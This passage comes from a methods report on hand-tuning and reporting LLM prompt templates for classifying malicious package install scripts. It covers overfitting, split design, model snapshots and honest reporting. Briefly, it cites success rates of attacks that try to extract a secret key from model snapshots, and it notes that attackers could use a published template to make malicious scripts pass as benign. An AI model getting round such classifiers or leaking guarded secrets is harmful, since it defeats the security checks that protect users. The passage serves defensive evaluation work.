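These answers can't explain why the validation score was too high, because the validation tasks covered other topics. The researchers also checked whether the answers helped on the 24 questions they came from, where the winning prompt scored 0.090 higher than the original, about the same gain as on new topics. With so few questions, the true gain could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.22, so this check alone doesn't rule out that the answers helped. But because the system could look the answers up, it answered 92% of these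 questions acceptably with either prompt, so knowing them in advance could add little.

The researchers then deleted the memorised answers and kept the general rules, such as giving the answer first and attaching one citation to each claim. On 100 test tasks, the shortened prompt gained 0.047 over the original, compared with 0.083 for the full version. They conclude that someone who wrote these rules by hand would get most of the improvement. However, neither the shortened prompt's gain nor the 0.036 difference between it and the full version is statistically significant. The rules also came from the optimiser, so the experiment doesn't show that a person would have thought of them.

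Memorised answers are more dangerous in a classification task, where the label is the whole answer and the model cannot look it up. Mitra and Mahmud tested this deliberately with 64 questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay in an American court. An early version of their optimiser raised accuracy from 68.8% to 73.4% without access to the questions, and to 95.3% when it received them as feedback. This was a single run, but a difference of 14 questions is too large to dismiss. It also shows that the CLIP result about random labels has little bearing here. The labels of 64 yes-or-no questions contain at most 44 nats of information, and prompts that an optimiser writes for a language model are usually long enough to hold much more.

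The two researchers checked for copied text in their main experiments by searching each prompt for runs of eight words that also occurred in the data. They found none in 16 of 19 prompts, and only stock phrases in the other three. A security team can run the same search on its template in a few seconds, and can also search for server addresses, package names and file names from the development set. This search won't find paraphrases, such as a rule that describes one particular attack without naming it.

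### Changed answers behind a small gain

A template can keep its average gain on new cases and still fail on cases that the old template got right. Mitra and Mahmud counted how many test cases changed from wrong to right, and from right to wrong, when the tuned prompt replaced the first one. The table gives some of their results.

| Task and model | Newly right | Newly wrong | Net change | Test cases |
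|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | −1 | 49 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4.1 Mini | 7 | 6 | +1 | 49 |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | +8 | 393 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 4 | +2 | 42 |
| Following instructions, GPT-4.1 Mini | 12 | 2 | +10 | 42 |

In five of the nine combinations of task and model, churn was at least five times as large as the net change. The new wording probably caused most of this churn. When the researchers ran an unchanged prompt twice on the 42 instruction-following cases with GPT-4o-mini, only one outcome changed, compared with ten for the tuned prompt. However, their evidence on run-to-run variation is limited and covers only two of the tasks.

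The only security material in these experiments is the computer security subject in the general-knowledge questions. With GPT-4o-mini, validation accuracy on this subject rose by eight points (two of 25 questions) and test accuracy fell by 1.5 points (one of 66). With GPT-4.1 Mini, validation accuracy fell by four points and test accuracy rose by three. Chance would produce changes of one or two questions even if the tuning had no effect.

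You can't always tell from reading a tuned prompt whether its gain will hold on new cases. For GPT-4.1 Mini, the optimiser replaced a one-sentence hearsay instruction with a six-step procedure for checking, for example, whether a statement was made out of court and what it was meant to prove. The procedure reads like sensible legal advice and isn't tied to particular cases. It raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%, but on the test the model got 36 of 49 right instead of 35. For the instruction-following task, the new instruction was to list every requirement in the request and check the draft against them. This raised validation accuracy by 14 points and test accuracy by 24. A general rule can still be wrong, or the model may apply it badly to cases the optimiser hasn't seen.

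Reducing churn may not improve accuracy. In a small experiment on the hearsay task, Mitra and Mahmud showed the optimiser which cases its last edit had fixed and which it had broken. On average, 3.1 of the 25 feedback cases then changed outcome each round, compared with 5.2 without this information. But test accuracy fell more than five points below the first prompt's in both conditions.

The invented team should look separately at cases that the old template got right and the new one gets wrong. If the new template catches three more attacks but misses two that the old one caught, the team should read those two scripts before switching. They may have something in common that an attacker could use.

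### Harder tasks and other models

So far, the new cases resembled the ones used for tuning. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TextReg*, deliberately used different ones. They tuned prompts on logic puzzles with three objects and tested them on puzzles with five and seven. They also tuned prompts on one set of school mathematics problems and tested them on two others. They compared the tuned prompts with an untuned prompt that asks the model to reason step by step.

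Prompts from TextGrad, a well-known prompt optimiser, did worse than the untuned prompt in 14 of 24 combinations of test and model, better in seven and equally well in three. On one small model, Phi-3.5-Mini, prompts from another optimiser, REVOLVE, did worse on all six tests. On the five-object logic puzzles, the model scored 43.4% with REVOLVE's prompts and 57.0% with the untuned prompt. Tuning also produced clear gains, such as on puzzles about tracking shuffled objects, where TextGrad's prompts raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B from 58.8% to 69.7%. The tuned figures are averages over four runs.

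The researchers attribute the losses to prompts that grow longer and accumulate narrow rules. For an object-counting task, they give the example of a rule that tomatoes count as vegetables, where a broader rule would tell the model to list every item before counting. Their own optimiser discards corrections that fit only the current examples. When an edit makes the prompt longer or narrower, the optimiser has the text rewritten to be shorter or more general. Its prompts beat the untuned prompt in 21 of the 24 combinations.

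This supports the idea that narrow rules do harm, but the researchers also changed models, tuning the prompts on Qwen2.5-7B and then testing them on four others. That change may explain part of the loss, since earlier tests found that good wordings often don't transfer between models. All of these models are small, and a stronger one might be better at ignoring a rule that doesn't apply.

### Later dates, other projects and new attackers

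Held-out scripts drawn at random from the same collection can't show how well a template works when attackers change their methods. Suppose 12 of the invented team's 100 malicious scripts are near-copies from one attacker. If the team picks 25 malicious scripts at random for development, there is about a 97% chance that both the development and held-out sets contain some of the 12. A rule that identifies this attacker's scripts would then help on the held-out set too, and the team would mistake it for a general improvement.

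The remedy is to group related cases before dividing them. In a split by date, the team develops the template on scripts published before a certain day and tests it on later ones. This matches real use, where every script is newer than the template. If the test scripts also appeared after the model's training ended, the model can't have memorised them, as may have happened with some of the older vulnerabilities in Nong and colleagues' tests.

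A split by project keeps all versions of a package, and all packages by the same author, on the same side of the split. Loose and colleagues found a loss with such a split in models they had trained on the code. The loss for a template may be smaller, because a few sentences of instructions can't hold as much detail about a project, though worked examples copied from a project would increase it.

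A split by attacker is the hardest, because the team rarely knows who wrote a script. It can instead group scripts that share long passages of code or send data to the same server. Lumer and colleagues applied the same idea when they split questions by topic. In their first run, the gain was 0.112 on new questions about topics from the feedback tasks and 0.079 on new topics. The difference is in the expected direction but could be due to chance.

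Grouping also shows how little independent evidence a collection contains. If 75 held-out attacks come from eight attackers, a template that misses one prolific attacker may miss a dozen scripts, so the usual standard error for 75 cases is too small. Counting how many of the eight attackers the template catches gives a more realistic, though very rough, measure.

When accuracy drops on one of these splits, the template may have overfitted, or the later scripts may be harder for any template. The team can find out which by running its first draft on the same scripts. If the first draft and template 4 both lose ten points, template 4 has kept its whole gain. If only template 4 loses ten points, the tuning fitted something specific to the older scripts.

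### How much of a gain to expect

The low-capacity argument holds for short prompts and thousands of cases, and it explains why tuned prompts are less fragile than their freedom of wording might suggest. It does not cover an 80-word template written on 50 cases. In the experiments that tested prompts on similar new cases, gains usually shrank but often survived. The average loss was about a third of the gain in Mitra and Mahmud's runs, and between a quarter and three fifths in those of Lumer and colleagues. In Ji's tests, two versions had the same small gain on 24 cases, but on new cases one did better than the original and the other did worse. On harder or different tasks, some tuned prompts did worse than untuned ones.

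Hardly any of this evidence comes from security work. The tasks were news research, checking claims, exam questions, word puzzles and mathematics, and in most of them a program did the tuning. A person makes fewer attempts than an optimiser and may notice an absurd rule, but also rereads the same 50 scripts and may tailor the prompt to them. The closest result comes from Tony and colleagues, whose optimised instructions for writing safer code kept an advantage on 114 new programming tasks for most models. However, writing safe code is a different task from recognising an attack, and nobody in that experiment was trying to get around the instructions.

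The specific changes made during tuning are probably a better guide than any average to whether gains will hold on new cases. The invented team gained 13 scripts between its first draft and template 4. The six gained from the one-word answer should carry over best, because a readable answer helps with any script, including new ones. The five from the definition of "benign" are less certain, and the two from the worked examples could be luck.

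## What to report when a template was tuned by hand

Readers can judge whether a gain will last only if they know how the team wrote, chose and tested its template. Security papers that use language models often leave out part of this.

### What published papers leave out

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2026) checked 72 papers for nine common pitfalls. The papers came from eight leading conferences on security and software engineering in 2023 and 2024, and two reviewers read each paper. Every paper had at least one pitfall, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls the reviewers found.

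One of the nine pitfalls is prompt sensitivity. The reviewers count a paper as having it if the paper uses the same prompt for all models and experiments, or if its prompt isn't expressive enough for the task. They judged that 23 papers (31.9%) had it fully, partly or probably, and five of those papers discussed it.

This definition covers how researchers set up a study. It doesn't cover how much scores change when the prompt is reworded, how many prompts the researchers tried, or which cases they used to choose between them. A paper could avoid this pitfall even if it tuned 50 prompts for each model on its own test set and reported only the best. The 31.9% is therefore not an estimate of how many published scores are too high.

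The most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model. It affected 53 papers fully and nine partly, and none of them discussed it. A snapshot is one exact, dated version of a model, and a provider may offer several under one name. To show why this matters, Evertz and colleagues rebuilt a published detector of hateful tweets. The original paper had identified its model only as GPT-4. They used the original template, which asks the model a series of questions, with three OpenAI models from the GPT-4 family. The false-positive rates and d′ in the table are calculated from the published figures, which are consistent with a test set of 416 tweets, 156 of them hateful.

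| Model | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4-0613 | 88.7% | 87.1% | 82.1% | 7.3% | 2.4 |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 77.2% | 95.5% | 41.0% | 1.2% | 2.0 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 82.5% | 88.1% | 61.5% | 5.0% | 1.9 |

With the same template, accuracy differed by up to 11.5 points between models. Most of the difference comes from the decision threshold. The second model missed 59% of the hateful tweets but produced only three false positives, and the differences in d′ are less than two standard errors. The models' explanations support this. The oldest model classified a crude insult about unvaccinated people as hate, while GPT-4.1 identified the insult but labeled it only toxic because it didn't incite violence or hatred. Evertz and colleagues think a more tailored prompt could probably correct such shifts, but a team would have to notice them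 first.

The three models aren't strictly snapshots of one model, because the second is a version of GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1 is a later, separately named model. The same paper also compares two snapshots of a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, that were told to keep a key secret. In 1,000 attempts on each, attacks designed to extract the key succeeded 4.6% of the time on one snapshot and 16.1% on the other.

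### When the prompt changes the conclusion

Researchers also use a model's labels to answer larger questions, and a different prompt can reverse the answer. Suppose the invented team wants to know whether attacks are more common in new packages than in old ones, and has the model label 1,000 install scripts from each group. In both groups, 5% of the scripts are malicious, and the model catches 88% of these. But new packages download more files, so the model wrongly flags 30% of their harmless scripts, compared with 24% for old packages. In total, it flags 329 scripts from new packages and 272 from old ones (p ≈ 0.005). The team would report a difference in attack rates that doesn't exist, and a template with a different rule about downloads might not have produced it.

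Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such mistakes happen in social science. ("Hacking" here refers to "p-hacking", trying many analyses until one gives a significant result, not to breaking into computers.) They collected 37 labelling tasks and 2,361 hypotheses. Each hypothesis is about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour manifestos. They had 18 models label the texts, with five to seven prompts per task, and compared the conclusion from each set of labels with the one from human labels.

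The best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time, and the smallest models about half the time. GPT-4o produced a significant difference for 26% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed none. It missed 32% of the differences that the human labels did show and reversed another 4%.

Some caution is warranted with these rates because the human labels are also only a sample. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.06 and the model's labels give 0.04, the study counts an error, although the two results hardly differ. Errors were most common near the 0.05 threshold, where the rate of false differences approached 70%. But they were also common further from it, so borderline results explain only part of the problem.

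By choosing among the study's 18 models and five prompts per model, a researcher could produce a false difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no true difference existed, and hide 98.1% of the true differences. That gives 90 possible attempts. Even if each attempt had only the usual 5% chance of a false positive and all were independent, at least one would give a false positive 99% of the time. The 94.4% is therefore mainly a warning about unreported attempts, since a single significant result means little if a researcher could have picked it from 90.

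On one task, even a model and prompt with an F1 of 0.93 led to wrong conclusions half the time. As in the example of new and old packages, a few errors can badly distort a conclusion if they are more common in one group than in the other.

Baumann and colleagues tested 21 remedies that use some human labels. Using 100 human labels and no model labels reduced false differences to about 10%. Mixing human and model labels without a correction left the rate at 30% or more. Two statistical methods use the human labels to correct for the model's errors. One of them reduced false differences to the intended 5% with 100 human labels, but such corrections raised the share of missed differences by as much as 60 percentage points. The lowest overall error rate, about 20%, came from using 1,000 human labels alone. Picking the model that did best on the human-labelled sample helped by only about four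 points compared with always using GPT-4o.

A team that needs a label for every script can't replace the model with 100 human labels, but it can follow the study's advice to decide on models, prompts and settings in advance where possible and to report every combination tried.

### A fixed template, the best one or the average

Even if a team publishes all its scores, it has to decide which one to put first. Suppose it tests two models with three templates on a very large set of new scripts, so that luck plays almost no part:

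| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Template A | 82% | 78% |
| Template B | 70% | 77% |
| Template C | 73% | 79% |
| Average | 75% | 78% |

If the team uses template B for both models, Y leads by seven points. If each model gets its best template, X leads by three, and if the team averages over the templates, Y leads by three. All three results are correct, but they measure different things.

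A fixed template is best for a controlled comparison. Everything except the model stays the same, nobody can favour a model by working harder on its prompt, and other people can easily repeat the test when a new model appears. But the template may happen to suit one of the models, as template B suits Y, which is why Evertz and colleagues treat using a single prompt for all models as a pitfall.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators, recommends always scoring answers in the same way, but says that whether the prompts should also be the same depends on the purpose of the test. The network has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union.

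A model's score with its best template shows what someone can achieve with that model. This matters to buyers, who would deploy the model with the best template they found. It matters even more in capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, including dangerous things such as breaking into computer systems. If a model fails such a test with a weak prompt, an attacker with a better prompt might still succeed.

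The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "elicitation" to mean bringing out a model's full abilities with better prompts, tools or repeated attempts. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which these techniques improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. In 2026, AISI found that giving AI agents more computation during a test also changes their measured capability.

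Which template counts as "the best" depends on how much effort went into finding it. A company could favor its own model by trying 50 templates for it and only one for a competitor's. AISI relates its experiments to different kinds of attackers, who vary in skill, expertise and computing resources, so an evaluator can at least say which kind of attacker a score represents. AISI's protocol also calls for a baseline and a pilot study, and its researchers report techniques that failed as well as those that worked.

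A score can also be too high because the evaluators tuned the prompt on the test cases. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It suggests using two to five cases for first experiments and 70 to 80% for tuning, and reserving 20 to 30% for the final test. Its guidance builds on a draft that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft describes voluntary practices for choosing benchmarks, running tests and reporting results.

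The average score over many templates is the best guide to ordinary use, where people write their own prompts and rarely tune them. It also has no selection bias, because no template is chosen for its score. But the average depends on which templates are included, and a few clumsy ones can lower it for reasons that have little to do with the model. It can also hide a wording on which the model fails badly, so the International Network suggests reporting worst-case figures in risk assessments.

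The invented team will use one template with one model, so it should lead with that template's score on the held-out scripts. The average over 20 templates would include 19 that it will never use. If the team also wants to recommend a model to others, it should compare the models twice, first using the same template for all of them and then using the best template for each. It should try the same number of candidate templates for every model and compute the final scores on new scripts.

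### What to include

The following information lets a reader judge a hand-tuned template:

- **The number of candidates**, including discarded ones, and the rule for choosing between them. The best of 20 is likely to owe more of its score to luck than a template that had no competitors. The International Network also advises recording what changed in each version, why, and how the results changed.
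- **Who saw which cases.** Once a template's writer has read the model's errors on a script, that script no longer counts as new. People who label test scripts should not see the model's answers first, since these could influence their judgement.
- **The size of each set and the rule for splitting them**, with the number of positives. A random split can put near-copies of one attack on both sides, and a test with only five attacks says little about recall.
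- **The full template and the parser**, with the number of unreadable answers and how the team scored them. A summary such as "we asked the model to act as an analyst" leaves out details that can change the score. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of a company that compares models, includes prompt templates and the search pattern for extracting multiple-choice answers.
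- **The snapshot**, the date and the settings, such as temperature and reasoning effort. For an open model, the provider and the degree of compression matter too. In the secret-key test by Evertz and colleagues, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded 21% of the time on the uncompressed model, 10% on a lightly compressed version and 32% on the most heavily compressed one.
- **Results from several runs.** Answers can vary even at temperature zero, for example because a provider processes requests in batches, so a small gain may be only noise.
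- **A confidence interval for the held-out score.** The same 75% could come from 15 of 20 scripts or from 1,500 of 2,000.
- **The difference from a plain template on the same cases**, with the number of cases that changed in each direction. This shows what the tuning achieved and which cases it made worse. *Measuring what Matters*, a 2025 review of benchmarks, likewise recommends statistical comparisons and an analysis of errors.
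- **The spread over several paraphrases** that the team wrote before the final test. A wide spread suggests that a small edit or a new snapshot could undo the gain. If one paraphrase scores higher than the chosen template, the team shouldn't switch to it and report that score, because it would then be choosing on the held-out scripts.
- **Precision at the expected base rate.** The figure from a half-malicious collection is far too high for real use.

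If a team publishes the full template, attackers can use it to adjust a malicious script until the model classifies it as benign. A team that worries about this can show the template to reviewers privately and publish only a description. Before the final test, it can also publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the exact text. Anyone who later sees the template can recompute the hash and check that the team didn't change the wording after the test.

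### With only 50 labelled cases

The hypothetical team set aside 150 scripts, but many teams have only 50 in total. The International Network's percentages would leave those teams 10 to 15 for the final test. If a template gets 12 of 15 right, the 95% interval runs from 55% to 93%, which is too wide to be very useful. According to the guidance, the percentages are a rule of thumb and the number of cases matters more.

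One option is nested cross-validation, which Cawley and Talbot advise. The team splits its 50 labelled scripts into five groups of ten. For each group, it chooses a template using the other 40 scripts, then scores that template on the ten. If the templates contain worked examples from the labelled scripts, the choice on each set of 40 needs its own cross-validation, which is why the method is called nested. Suppose the chosen templates get 38 of the 50 scripts right. The team can then report that its way of choosing templates reaches about 76% accuracy, with a rough 95% interval of 63% to 86%.

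This estimate will still be too high if the team revised its templates after reading errors on all 50 scripts. A prompt optimiser can start again for each group and write new templates without seeing the ten test scripts, but the team can't do the same because it has already read the errors on those scripts.

A better option is to freeze the template and test it on newly labeled scripts. The team saves the exact template, parser and settings and changes nothing until the test is over. A team could label 100 scripts in under four hours at the pace of the expert npm review by Guo and colleagues, which took roughly two minutes per package version. With 100 scripts, the 95% interval for an accuracy of 75% would extend about eight points in each direction.

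If attacks are rare, the team can estimate precision by running the frozen template on scripts from real use and labeling a random sample of those it flags. If five of 100 flagged scripts are malicious, precision is about 5%, with an interval from 2% to 11%. This estimate doesn't require a guess about the base rate. Recall is much harder to measure this way. If there are 12 attacks among 5,560 unflagged scripts, a random sample of 100 will contain none about 80% of the time. To measure recall, the team would still need a separate collection of known attacks, preferably recent ones.

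If nobody can label more scripts, the team should call the result exploratory. It could write: "With this template, the model classified 41 of 50 scripts correctly. The team wrote the template and chose it from 20 candidates using these same scripts, so its accuracy on new scripts is unknown and probably lower." This would help someone decide whether the approach deserves a proper test, but it doesn't justify letting the model approve scripts without human review.

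### An honest version of "82%"

Suppose the invented team chooses template 4 and then runs it on its 150 held-out scripts, where it gets 113 right. Instead of "our prompt reaches 82%", the team could write:

> Template 4 correctly labelled 113 of 150 held-out install scripts (75%, 95% interval 68% to 82%). It caught 61 of 75 attacks and raised false alarms on 23 of 75 harmless scripts. The team chose it by accuracy from 20 candidates, using 50 other scripts on which it scored 82%. The people who wrote the templates had read the errors on those 50 scripts, but nobody ran a template on the 150 until the choice was final. Two analysts labelled the 150 without seeing the model's answers. A plain question that asked for a one-word answer got 99 of the 150 right. Template 4 corrected 24 of its errors and made 10 new ones, a gain of nine points (95% interval 2 to 17, p = 0.02). Two more runs of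 template 4 got 111 and 114 right, and five paraphrases written in advance got between 105 and 115. The parser could read every answer. All 200 scripts came from one collection, which the team split at random, so near-copies of some attacks may be in both sets. If one script in 74 is malicious in real use, only about 3.5% of the flagged scripts will be attacks. The appendix contains all 20 templates with their scores, the parser, and the model's snapshot, settings and dates of use.

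The 82% is still reported, but the reader can now see that it comes from the scripts used to choose the template. The plain baseline is the team's second template, because part of any improvement over the first draft would have come only from the parser now being able to read the answers.

Precision may matter most to the people who use the system. Among 7,400 scripts, the model would catch about 81 of 100 attacks and raise about 2,240 false alarms. That is probably too many to review, but the model might still be useful as a second check on scripts that already look suspicious. If one in ten of those were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, precision would be about 23%.

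A team with room for only one sentence could write: "The best of 20 templates got 75% of 150 new scripts right (95% interval 68% to 82%), but at a base rate of one attack in 74, only about 3.5% of its alarms would be real."
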